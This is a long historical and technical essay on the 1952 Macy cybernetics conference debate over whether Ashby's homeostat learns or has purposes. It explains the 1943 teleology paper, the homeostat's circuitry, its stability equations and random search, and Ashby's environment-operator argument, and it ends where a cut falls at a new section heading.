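# The 1952 Macy conference dispute over whether Ashby's homeostat learns or has purposes

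## The Macy conferences and the cyberneticians' definition of purpose before 1952

On 20 March 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby told a conference in New York about the homeostat, a machine he had built in 1948. It consists of four interconnected electrical units, which change their own connections until all four needles stay near the centre. Ashby claimed that the machine does what an animal does when it adapts. Julian Bigelow, an American engineer, doubted this. The homeostat tries sets of connections in random order until it becomes stable, and Bigelow asked in what sense that is learning. The answer mattered because several people in the room had already credited machines with purposes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had argued that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, whatever its makers want from it. The two men who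 ended up defending Ashby, the chairman Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, had built on that argument. They had accepted that a torpedo has purposes, so they had to decide what else to attribute to machines, and on what evidence.

### The conferences

The 1952 meeting was the ninth of ten that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, sponsored between 1946 and 1953. Their subject was cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The series grew out of a small meeting in May 1942. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth presented ideas there that he had been developing with Wiener and Bigelow. Some machines and all animals behave as if they were aiming at something, and Rosenblueth explained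 this by circular causation, in which the effects of a system's actions come back to it and alter what it does next. This explanation does not require a future event to act on the present. McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson heard him and pressed for a larger meeting, which Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of the foundation's medical office, arranged as soon as the war was over.

Each of the early conferences lasted two full days. Members gave papers, but most of the time went to discussion, and speakers could expect to be interrupted with questions and objections. McCulloch decided who spoke. In his *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, written for the tenth meeting, he admitted that before giving people the floor he watched their faces and guessed whether they would keep to the point and which side they would take. He also chose who attended.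 Pias (2004), in *Cybernetics*, describes him counting out three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists and so on, and turning away outsiders who asked to attend.

The Macy group had discussed machine learning, in a loose sense, before Ashby arrived. At the first conference, Bateson distinguished learning from learning to learn and asked whether a computer could do either. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* recounts that in 1951 the British physicist Donald MacKay suggested that an automaton could make inductive inferences if it used random strategies. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that randomness can only make problem-solving less efficient. A year later, Ashby brought the group a machine that depends on random trials, but Savage did not attend that conference.

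### Who was there in March 1952

Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann, the two best-known members, had left the group before the eighth conference and attended none of the later ones, including the one in 1952. McCulloch opened the 1952 meeting by complaining that clashing schedules kept several regulars away and that military and official secrecy prevented some members, including von Neumann, from discussing their current work. He told the tenth conference that Wiener was happily absorbed in relativity theory and that he wished Wiener would come back. McCulloch was trying to hold the series together, and his explanations may be kinder than the full story. It is less clear whether Rosenblueth attended. The American Society for Cybernetics records no absence for him but warns that its list of core members is not definitive for any single meeting. Bigelow, at least, was present to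 speak for the 1943 paper.

The people who matter most for the dispute are these:

- W. Ross Ashby, psychiatrist and builder of the homeostat, a guest at this one conference only.
- Julian Bigelow, engineer, who worked with Wiener during the war and afterwards on von Neumann's computer at Princeton.
- Walter Pitts, logician, who had shown with McCulloch how networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations.
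- Warren McCulloch, neuropsychiatrist and chairman of all ten conferences.
- Jerome Wiesner, electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a guest.
- G. Evelyn Hutchinson, ecologist at Yale and a member since 1946.
- J. Z. Young, British zoologist, a guest, who studied how octopuses learn.
- Henry Quastler, radiologist, a guest, who was trying to measure the complexity of organisms in units of information.
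- Gregory Bateson, anthropologist, who recalled in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) that his earlier work had come close to cybernetics but had lacked the concept of negative feedback.

The programme covered very different subjects. The complete reprint of the transcripts, *Cybernetics* (2016), keeps the talks in their original order. Bateson spoke on humour and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie on emotion before Ashby gave his talk, "Homeostasis". The physiologist Walter Cannon coined that word for the way a body holds its temperature, blood sugar and other crucial quantities steady. Young, who trained live animals, spoke next, on octopuses. Ashby later gave a second talk, on a mechanical chess player.

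### The transcript as evidence

Almost everything known about the exchange comes from the Transactions, the edited transcript of the ninth conference. The bibliography at ashby.info places Ashby's session on pages 73 to 108. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist Hans Lukas Teuber, all members of the group, edited the volume.

The editors substantially reworked the transcripts. Stenographers had recorded the first conferences that the foundation published, and von Foerster remembered having to turn their notes into natural dialogue. In 1949 the participant John Stroud urged the editors to use tape recorders and offered to bring his own. The rewriting continued even after recording improved. In a draft foreword to the volume on the eighth conference, which Pias found among the surviving papers, von Foerster described the editors' job as arranging,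 smoothing, clarifying and condensing. He wanted to keep first names and a few jokes and sharp remarks because they helped the discussion along. Teuber and Mead then rewrote the foreword so thoroughly that Teuber asked him whether he still recognised his child. In a letter of January 1953, McCulloch explained that nothing was printed until every speaker had had the chance to "delete the more objectionable phrases".

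The Transactions are therefore good evidence of the positions that Ashby, Bigelow and the others were willing to publish under their names. They are weaker evidence of the exact words and the order of the remarks, since an editor who arranges and condenses may bring an objection closer to its answer than it was in the discussion. The tone is probably the least reliable part of the record. An exchange that is sharp in print was probably at least as sharp when spoken, and an abrupt turn in the argument may mark a cut. McCulloch thought that his own summary showed more agreement than the published volumes did, but a chairman's memory of consensus also deserves some suspicion.

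### Behaviour, purpose and feedback in the 1943 paper

The 1943 paper that Bigelow had signed came out of wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach a German aircraft, which could turn in that time. Wiener proposed a machine that would estimate an aircraft's future position from its past positions (Malapi-Nelson 2015, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*), and Bigelow was the engineer on the project. Anyone who works on such a device soon starts talking about what it is trying to hit, and the paper was an attempt to make that language respectable. Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

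Rosenblueth and colleagues treat any object, living or not, as separate from its surroundings for the purpose of study. The object's output is any change it produces in the surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. Its behaviour is any change of the object, in relation to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They leave the object's internal workings to a different kind of study, which they call functional. Because their definition of behaviour covers nearly everything that happens, they narrow it by dividing behaviour into two classes, then dividing one of those classes in two, and so on.

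They first classify behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy of its output, even if it stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it steers using energy that remains in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. By this definition, not every machine is purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in good order, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun can serve a marksman, but a man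 can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. A goal is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, and engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this sort.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purpose, with its soft phrase "may interpret", is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. The paper supports the concept with the example of voluntary action. A man who decides to drink from a glass of water selects the purpose, and the sequence of muscle contractions follows automatically. The paper treats this as a fact of physiology rather than an interpretation. The argument is a little odd, because the paper had just set aside the internal workings of things. Philosophers soon attacked the definition.

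The third division matters most, and it depends on negative feedback, an arrangement in which a deviation produces an effect that reduces it. For example, if someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the temperature falls and the thermostat turns on the heating, which brings the room back to 20. That temperature is also a stable equilibrium, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. After a large one, such as opening every window in a hard frost, the heating may never catch up. Stable equilibrium is the broader concept, since a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl with nothing measuring how far it has moved.

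Feedback can also amplify a disturbance instead of correcting it. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, stated the condition in terms of gain, the ratio of a disturbance's size after one trip round the circuit to its size at the start. Suppose the radiators respond late, and a drop of four degrees leads to an overshoot of two and then a drop of one. The gain is one half and the swings die away. With a gain of one, they continue unchanged. With a gain of one and a half, a drop of four degrees leads to an overshoot of six and then a drop of nine, and the swings grow until something breaks or some limit stops them. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same fault in patients with damage to the cerebellum, the part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more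 and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback of this kind.

Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback from the goal while it is under way, and some does not. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to correct the movement, and an engineer can aim a machine at a lamp even if the machine is insensitive to light. A torpedo, however, keeps receiving signals from its target and uses them to correct its course. If the target moves after the action starts, the snake will miss but the torpedo will turn, so an observer can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart without looking inside. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" adds, rather confusingly, that all purposeful behaviour can be said to need negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct the action at some time, as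 when the snake sees the frog before striking. But the paper reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the remaining error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose.

Traditional teleology explained an event by a final cause, which came later in time than its effect. Scientists had rejected final causes, and the idea of purpose along with them. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to restore the idea of purpose without backward causation. A torpedo's course depends at each moment on signals that have already reached it, so a machine can be both fully deterministic and teleological.

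The last division separates behavior that predicts from behavior that only pursues. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has only one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. The authors thought that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

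They admitted that each of these divisions picks out a feature that happened to interest them and leaves an "amorphous remainder", and that they could equally well have sorted behaviour into continuous and discontinuous. They valued the scheme because it applied to both machines and organisms. They had found no quality of behaviour that belonged to one and was missing in principle from the other, although the two differ greatly in material and construction.

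McCulloch and Pitts accepted the main conclusion and extended it. In the *Recapitulation*, which closed a conference on teleological mechanisms after the war, they said that a machine needs a closed circuit of activity to have a goal, as the governor of a steam engine has, and that which goal it has depends on what it can discriminate and compute. They also counted devices that only keep some internal quantity constant as goal-seeking, and called them homeostatic. This went beyond the 1943 examples, in which the purposeful machine or animal always has an outside object to reach, whether a ship, a glass or a mouse.

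Bigelow therefore questioned Ashby from within this programme, whose standards he had defended against a psychologist a year earlier. At the eighth conference, Herbert Birch had distinguished mere interaction between animals from "true communication", which in his view involved anticipation, intention and learning. Rosenblueth and Bigelow rejected these as vague mentalist notions. Bigelow need not have changed sides when he then pressed Ashby on how the homeostat learns, because a strict behaviourist can ask how a learning machine's outward behaviour differs from that of a machine that has hit on a stable setting by luck. The American Society for Cybernetics is thus too quick to find his questioning ironic. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (Rosenblueth and Wiener, 1950), which answered a critic of the 1943 paper, does not carry Bigelow's name, but this is little evidence that his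 views had changed.

The 1943 paper could not have settled his question in any case, because it defines purpose, teleology and several orders of prediction, but not learning. Its only remark about learning in machines is that in a robot built with the technology of the day, learning and memory "would be quite rudimentary".

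## How the homeostat works

Ashby built the homeostat to demonstrate an argument he had worked out on paper between 1940 and 1947. He argued that an animal is well adapted when it and its surroundings together form a system in stable equilibrium. He added that a machine whose connections change whenever it becomes unstable will keep changing until it happens to become stable. The homeostat is a small machine of this kind that runs slowly enough for people to watch.

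### Adaptation as stable equilibrium

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) introduced the problem through the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw, or crouch and stalk them. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. The kitten did not inherit this behaviour, so something in its nervous system has changed for the better. Ashby assumed that the nervous system is a machine and asked what sort of machine could change in this way.

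Ashby thought the difficulty lay in coordination. An engine driver who sees a red signal bends his elbow to close the throttle. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. Whether the activity of the nerve cells that bend his elbow is correct depends on where he stands and what his other nerve cells are doing. Ashby looked for a property that belongs to a whole system but to none of its parts, and stability is such a property. Two stable machines can form an unstable system when joined, and two unstable machines can form a stable one.

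To connect stability with survival, Ashby defined the essential variables of a species as the closely linked quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to live. A man is unharmed if his hair goes from four inches to one, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Cannon's examples of homeostasis easily fit this definition. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver releases more glucose. When it rises too far, the pancreas secretes insulin and the liver removes some of the glucose.

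Ashby applied the same definition to behaviour that passes through the outside world. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a way down to it, but both restore the water in their blood. Ashby therefore treated adaptation as a case of stable equilibrium in the system made up of the animal and its environment. Asaro (1999, *Bibliography*) lists his first paper on the subject, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", under 1940.

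This account rests on a definition that Ashby admitted he could not fully justify without comparing it with all the known facts about behaviour. The definition works best for eating, drinking and avoiding injury, but it is harder to see which essential variable a child protects by learning the multiplication table.

### Machines that break

Equilibrium explains how a thermostat holds a temperature, but not how a kitten comes to sit in the right place. A thermostat wired backwards heats a room that is already too hot, and continues to do so until something changes the wiring. Ashby worked on this problem through the war, in a 196-page booklet, *The Origin of Adaptation* (1941), and in his private notebooks. A book outline in *Volume 07 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1943) moves from equilibrium to "change of organisation" and then to "breaks".

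In "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error" (1945), Ashby proposed that a machine could become stable by breaking. Almost any machine breaks if something drives its variables far enough from their usual values. For example, moving parts fly apart at high speed, and insulation fails under high voltage. The broken machine still obeys the laws of physics, but it is a different machine, with different connections and therefore different conditions for equilibrium. If it is unstable too, its variables again move too far from their usual values and something else breaks. This continues until the machine reaches a stable organization, which keeps its variables within bounds.

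One of Ashby's own examples shows a weakness in the argument. A weight hangs on a piece of elastic. If someone pulls the weight down too far, the elastic snaps and the weight falls. The elastic cannot snap again, so the system has made its only possible change without becoming stable. Breaking leads to stability only if the machine can break many times and some of the organizations it can reach are stable.

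In *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex: Automatic Development of Equilibrium in Self-Organizing Systems*, Ashby (1947) stated that a system is almost certain to reach equilibrium eventually if its organization keeps changing and each new organization has some chance of being stable. If that chance is p and the changes are independent, the probability that the system has found no stable organization after m changes is (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at one in ten, this is about 35 per cent after ten changes and less than 1 per cent after 44. Ashby concluded that a cortex which can reorganize itself in many ways must develop more and more states of equilibrium, whatever its physiology. He added in a note that the conditions around the animal may vary, but the environment must keep the same organization, and the theorem does not apply if that organization changes irregularly.

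A system can also stop breaking without coming to rest. Many thermostats settle into a small regular swing, and Ashby counted this as stable. The online essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* proposes replacing his word "equilibrium" with "attractor", the modern term for any state or cycle a system settles into. It also warns that some of his results need changing.

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) argued that a machine can obey fixed laws and still change its own organization. His explanation, which *Design for a Brain* gives at more length, depends on step-functions, his name for quantities that hold one value for a time and then jump to another. When a weight is attached to a piece of elastic, for example, the elastic's stiffness (the force it exerts for each centimetre of stretch) is a step-function, because it is constant until the elastic snaps and zero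 afterwards. Someone who watches only the weight sees it switch from one regular behaviour to another for no visible reason, while someone who also watches the elastic sees a single machine that follows the same laws throughout.

Ashby called a system ultrastable if it changes its own organization whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing when the variable stays within them. The homeostat can "break" repeatedly because it uses switches that move to a new position rather than parts that snap.

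### One unit

Ashby described the homeostat in "Design for a Brain", a 1948 article in *Electronic Engineering* whose title he later reused for his book. Each of the machine's four units has a pivoting magnet on top, which carries a wire. When people spoke of a unit's needle, they meant the position of this magnet.

1. The wire dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The voltage in the water changes steadily from one end to the other, so the wire picks up a voltage that depends on the needle's position.
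2. This voltage controls a valve, the predecessor of the transistor. When the needle is in the centre, the unit's output current is zero. When the needle moves to one side, current flows in one direction, and when it moves to the other side, current flows in the opposite direction. The current is roughly proportional to the needle's distance from the centre.
3. The output goes to the other three units, and each of them sends its own output back. A unit also receives its own output.
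4. Each of these four incoming currents passes through a commutator, which is a reversing switch, and a potentiometer, which lets through any chosen fraction of the current.
5. The currents then flow through four coils around the magnet. Each coil pushes the magnet to the left or right, and the magnet responds to the total.

For example, suppose the needle of unit 2 is ten degrees to the right and the potentiometer on its connection to unit 1 lets through half the current. Unit 1's magnet then receives a push to the right, half as strong as it would be with the potentiometer fully open. If an operator reverses the commutator, the push is equally strong but to the left. The connection therefore has a single value, with its sign set by the commutator and its size by the potentiometer.

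### Four units and two loops

The four units have sixteen connections, counting each unit's connection to itself, and thirty-two hand controls. A signal can travel among the units by twenty closed circuits, not counting each unit's loop through itself. If someone pushes one needle, the currents to the other three units change and their needles move, which changes the current that comes back to the first unit.

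With some settings, the needles all return to the centre and resist being moved away. With others, the slightest disturbance sends them outwards faster and faster. This feedback loop always operates, and its signals vary continuously with the needles' positions. In this respect the homeostat is like a thermostat, but more complicated. The feedback described so far does not make the machine ultrastable, because it does not change the settings.

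A separate loop changes the settings. An operator can disconnect the hand controls on an input and replace them with a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. The components wired to each position give the connection a different value. When the needle is about 45 degrees from the centre, the unit's output current becomes strong enough to close a relay. While the relay is closed, the uniselector moves one position every two or three seconds. When the needle returns within this limit, the relay opens and the uniselector stays where it is.

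The needles stand for the essential variables, and the 45-degree limits stand for the boundaries those variables should not cross. Ashby pointed out that in an animal, such a switch would have to operate before the variable reached a fatal value.

The relay is either open or closed, and it closes in the same way whether the needle has gone left or right, quickly or slowly. Its closing does not indicate which connection caused the trouble or whether the last setting was nearly good enough. So when the uniselector steps, the new value is unrelated to what was wrong with the old one. An experimenter can also force a step by holding a needle at its limit, which is how Ashby trained the machine.

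The length of the pause between steps mattered. If the uniselector moved too soon, it could leave a good setting before the needle had time to come back, and if it moved too late, a bad setting could do serious damage in the meantime. Ashby thought animals faced the same problem, since they can abandon a good method too early or persist too long with a useless one.

Ashby explained the difference between stability and ultrastability with the example of an automatic pilot. When connected correctly, it corrects the roll of an aeroplane. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons backwards, it increases every roll until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat connected backwards would also make the roll worse at first. Once the roll reached the limit, however, the uniselectors would start to step through other settings, and the machine would level the aeroplane at the first suitable one. Ashby admitted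 that the homeostat was badly suited to flying, and the example works only if the search ends before the aeroplane hits the ground.

An ultrastable system appeals to designers because it leaves them less to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must adjust at least a thousand quantities together. Ashby estimated that an ultrastable system of the same size would need only about six decisions, because its search would find the remaining settings.

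### The equations

The mathematics is fairly simple, because Ashby could neglect the inertia of the magnets. The water resists their movement so much that a push determines a magnet's speed rather than its acceleration, as with a spoon in honey. Let x1 to x4 be the distances of the four needles from the centre, and let x1' be the rate at which x1 changes. For the first needle, with time in suitable units,

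x1' = a11·x1 + a12·x2 + a13·x3 + a14·x4

and the other three needles have equations of the same form. Each needle's rate of change is thus a weighted sum of all four positions. The weights are the connection values, so a12 is the strength and direction of the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. On the homeostat they lie between −1 and +1. When a uniselector steps, it replaces one or more of the weights, and the needles begin to follow a new set of equations.

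Whether the needles return to the centre depends on the eigenvalues (Ashby called them "latent roots") of the table of weights. Each eigenvalue is the rate for one pattern of movement in which all the needles move away from the centre, or back towards it, at the same proportional rate. A pattern with an eigenvalue of −1 shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in each unit of time, and one with an eigenvalue of +0.4 grows by about half. When an eigenvalue is a complex number, the needles swing from side to side. Its real part gives the rate at which the swings grow or shrink, and its imaginary part gives their frequency.

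Any movement of the needles is a mixture of these patterns. If one grows, it eventually carries a needle to its limit. The system is therefore stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

Two units are enough to show how the search works. Suppose that

x1' = −x1 + a·x2

x2' = b·x1 − x2

The terms −x1 and −x2 mean that each needle would return to the centre if it were alone. The experimenter sets a, the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. Unit 2's uniselector supplies b, the connection from unit 1 to unit 2, and steps when unit 2's needle is at its limit. The eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab). The pair is stable when ab is less than 1, because both eigenvalues then have negative real parts. If ab is negative, the square root is imaginary, so the needles swing, but the real part is −1 and the swings die away. If ab is greater than 1, one eigenvalue is positive and the pair is unstable.

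The product ab is the gain around the loop from one unit to the other and back. A large negative gain is harmless here because the units respond without the delay that made the radiators in the earlier example overshoot more and more.

Let the values on the uniselector be +1, −1, −0.8 and +0.3, in that order.

| a, set by hand | b, from the uniselector | ab | Eigenvalues | What the uniselector does |
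|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0.41 and −2.41 | Steps on |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 ± 1.41i | Stays |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.41 and −2.41 | Steps on |
| −2 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.26 and −2.26 | Steps on |
| −2 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1 ± 0.77i | Stays |

At the start, a is 2 and b is +1. If unit 2's needle moves one degree in the growing pattern, it reaches 45 degrees after about nine units of time. The relay then closes and b becomes −1. The needle swings back through the centre to about 15 degrees on the other side, then settles.

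Now the experimenter reverses his connection, so that a is −2. Nothing happens while both needles are exactly in the centre, but even the smallest disturbance grows. When the needle of unit 2 reaches its limit, b changes to −0.8. The pair is still unstable and the needle stays out, so after the usual pause b changes to +0.3. The needle comes back and the uniselector stops.

The uniselector stops at the first stable value it reaches, even if it is not the best on the list. With a at 2, it stopped at −1 because −1 came before −0.8 and +0.3, which would also have been stable. An earlier failure does not rule a value out. The value +1 was unstable at the start but would have been stable after the reversal.

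With the last value, b = +0.3, the pair is stable whether a is 2 or −2, so the uniselector does not move if the experimenter reverses his connection again. Ashby recorded the same effect on the homeostat when he repeatedly reversed a commutator. After an early reversal, the uniselectors stepped to a setting that happened to be stable in both positions of the commutator, and later reversals produced no more steps.

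### A published run

One tracing in *Design for a Brain* comes from two units connected much as in the example. An operator set the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand, and unit 1's uniselector set the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. The tracing shows the movements of each unit's needle as a line and each step of the uniselector as a short stroke.

Ashby first pushed the needle of unit 2, and both needles returned to the centre. He then reversed the hand-controlled connection, and the needles moved steadily away from the centre until unit 1's uniselector stepped to a new position, which happened to be stable. The tracing shows that an upward movement of needle 2 moved needle 1 up before the reversal, but down after the uniselector stepped. The uniselector had reversed its own connection, which cancelled Ashby's reversal. When Ashby reversed the hand-controlled connection again, the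 uniselector took three steps to reach a stable position.

Two reversals and four steps are too few to test a theory, and Ashby presented the tracing only as a demonstration. The homeostat produced this result without any part that registers what the operator has done. Unit 1's connection ended up with the opposite sign because connections with the old sign left the needles unstable.

Another test supports the same point. After finishing the machine, Ashby tried complications he had not thought of while building it. In one case, he joined the magnets of two units with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The three units then in use became unstable, and the uniselectors stepped until the units were stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

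### What is random and what is determinate

Each of the four units has a uniselector with 25 positions, which gives 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. Ashby took the values from the table of random numbers published by the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, so he could not have arranged for the good settings to come early.

The list of values is the only random part of the machine, and it did not change once Ashby had soldered the components in place. The positions of the needles determine when a uniselector steps, and it always steps to the next position on its bank, so nothing during a run happens by chance. Ashby pointed out that eight quantities, the positions of the four needles and of the four uniselectors, determine everything the machine does next. If an operator could restore all eight exactly, the same run would follow.

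The homeostat searches randomly in the sense that it tries settings in an order unrelated to their merit. Someone who saw only the needles would see the machine try one way of behaving after another for no apparent reason, though they could predict every step if they had the wiring list.

The homeostat may not reach all 390,625 combinations. If all four needles stayed at their limits and the uniselectors stepped together, the machine would go through only 25 combinations before repeating. It can reach the others only if the needles cross their limits at different times. If every combination the machine can reach is unstable, the uniselectors will keep stepping forever. Ashby's definition of an ultrastable system avoids this difficulty by assuming so many possible changes that their finite number can be ignored.

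### How long the search takes

If a fraction p of the settings is stable, and each new setting is an independent draw, the machine needs an average of 1/p trials to find a stable one. If T is this average, the machine always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − p that trial fails and an average of T more are needed. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. When one setting in ten is stable, the search takes ten trials on average, although about one search in eight takes more than twenty.

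Small systems need few trials to become stable. A single unit connected only to itself has the equation x1' = a11·x1 and is stable whenever a11 is negative. About half of the random values are negative, so the unit needs two trials on average. In a published run with one unit, Ashby reversed the connection twice, and the uniselector needed one step the first time and four the second. With two variables and all four weights drawn at random, the chance of stability is one in four. If each variable would return to the centre by itself, as in the worked example, the chance rises to three in four.

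To study larger systems, Ashby filled square tables with random whole numbers from −9 to +9 and tested each for stability using a rule from the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, which does not require calculating the eigenvalues. The labour grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables made the test take about thirty-two times as long. He said that the results proved little, but they suggested that a large system assembled at random is very unlikely to be stable. He recommended assuming that any large system is unstable until there is evidence that it is stable.

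Ashby asked whether the homeostat could adapt if it had a hundred units instead of four. He wrote that an exact calculation was impossible, but that for practical purposes there was "no chance at all". This was a problem for the homeostat as a model of the human brain, which by his count has ten thousand million nerve cells.

Ashby gave numbers for a related case, in which a system has to find one setting that is stable in several different environments. He assumed that a setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, that these chances are independent, and that the search takes one second on average with one environment. Each further environment multiplies the time by ten, so three environments take 100 seconds and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. Ashby concluded that our brains do not work in this way, and that the principle of ultrastability "guarantees much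 less than it seems to".

The time grows so quickly because the system has to get every setting right at once. If it could find twenty settings one after another, keeping each while it looked for the next, the same assumptions would give an average of twenty seconds. A fully connected homeostat cannot do this, because a change in any connection can disturb every needle and upset what was already stable. Ashby's solution was to let parts of the system become temporarily independent of one another. He compared this with a learner driver who at first swerves towards the pavement whenever he changes gear, but later changes gear without affecting the steering. The rest of *Design for a Brain* develops the theory of such systems.

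## Ashby's talk of 20 March 1952 and the objections to random search as adaptation

Ashby opened his talk with the problem an animal has to solve and how to describe its surroundings, rather than with the homeostat. In the extracts from the Transactions that Malapi-Nelson reprints, the speakers argue mostly about environments up to page 86, and from page 95 they argue about whether animals search as the homeostat does.

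### The dials on a ship

Ashby first explained that by "alive" he meant keeping a fairly small number of essential variables within their limits. He pictured each variable as a pointer on a dial. A ship's engineer has the same task, because some of the dials on his control panel show quantities essential to the ship, and he must keep their needles in the proper range. Ashby concluded that the problem is "uniform between the inanimate and the animate" (p. 73).

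Malapi-Nelson takes this opening as a claim that life and machine behaviour are essentially identical. Ashby claims less than that, since two things can face the same problem without being the same kind of thing. The comparison also omits the difference that interested him most, which is that the kitten in front of the fire has to find out what its actions do, while a trained engineer already knows what each of his valves does.

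### The environment as an operator

Ashby then stated the problem mathematically. An operator is a rule that turns one set of quantities into another. Ashby represented the environment as an operator E, which turns the organism's actions into effects on its essential variables. The organism has to convert its brain into the inverse operator, E⁻¹, which goes from the effect the organism needs to the action that will produce it.

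Suppose the ship's engineer has two valves, A and B, and two dials, for boiler pressure and water level. One turn of A raises the pressure by 2 units and the level by 1. One turn of B raises each of them by 1. Then E is

change in pressure = 2A + B

change in level = A + B

where A and B are the numbers of turns. Solving these equations for A and B gives E⁻¹:

A = pressure needed − level needed

B = 2 × level needed − pressure needed

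If the pressure is 3 units too low and the level 1 unit too low, the engineer should open A by two turns and close B by one. The pressure then rises by 4 − 1 = 3 and the level by 2 − 1 = 1. An engineer who knew the inverse could correct any pair of errors at once, without trial and error.

Some operators have no inverse. If one turn of A raised both quantities by 2, and one turn of B raised both by 1, the two needles would always move together, and the engineer could not raise the pressure without also raising the level. Ashby said that if E⁻¹ does not exist, the organism cannot find a solution and dies. This is too strong, because the engineer could still correct an error that was the same on both dials. Ashby added that if E⁻¹ does exist, the animal may find several solutions. In ordinary algebra an inverse is unique, so he was probably using the word loosely, for any action that has the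 needed effect. A third valve would give the engineer many such actions.

The formulation is also stricter than Ashby's own theory requires. If a single valve raises the pressure by 2 units per turn, the exact inverse is half a turn for each missing unit. If the engineer instead makes k turns for each missing unit, waits for the result, and repeats, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2k. With k at 0.5, the error disappears in one round. With k at 0.3, 40 per cent of it remains after each round, and with k at 0.9, it changes sign each time but still shrinks. With k at 1.2, the swings grow, and with k at −0.5, the error doubles each round.

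Any value of k between 0 and 1 therefore brings the needle back eventually. A random search would have almost no chance of finding exactly 0.5, but half the values between −1 and +1 will work. The homeostat can succeed because it needs only one of many stable settings, not the exact inverse. Ashby told the meeting that he had introduced E and E⁻¹ only to state the problem clearly.

### Whether E can be defined

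Ashby asked the group whether E still has a "meaningful and rigorous" form when the system is grossly non-linear and contains delays. In a non-linear system, effects are not proportional to actions, so twice as many turns of a valve may produce four times the change, or none. Bigelow answered, "In general, no" (page 75). Wiesner thought they would all agree that it could be done, and Pitts called it certain. When Ashby asked again, Wiesner replied, "By definition, yes."

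Ashby recorded Pitts's reason in his journal, which Malapi-Nelson also quotes. If the environment is a physical mechanism, its existence ensures that E is well defined. The argument is sound as long as the environment is determinate, because each history of actions from a given starting state then has only one outcome, and E is the complete list of histories and outcomes. But the argument does not guarantee that anyone can write this list as a formula, or that the operator has an inverse.

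For example, suppose that the pressure rises by the square of the number of turns, whichever way the engineer turns the valve. This E is definite, but three turns in either direction raise the pressure by 9 units, and no amount of turning lowers it. If E instead involves a delay, E⁻¹ requires foresight, because when the pressure responds five minutes late, the engineer has to turn the valve five minutes before each disturbance arrives.

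Bigelow had worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the war and may have been thinking of what an engineer can calculate in practice. Pitts and Wiesner were answering a question about what exists, so all three could be right. Ashby got the agreement he wanted on the definition of E, but this did not explain how the brain could arrive at E⁻¹.

Ashby pressed the matter because he thought a theory of the brain also needs a theory of the environment. Without an environment, he said on page 86, "right" and "wrong" have no meaning. One can state clearly what will happen only after naming an environment, say E47, and joining the brain to it. The example of the two connected homeostat units supports this view. Whether a uniselector value was stable depended on the connection the experimenter had set, so nobody could call the value good or bad by itself.

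### Environments whose parts separate for a time

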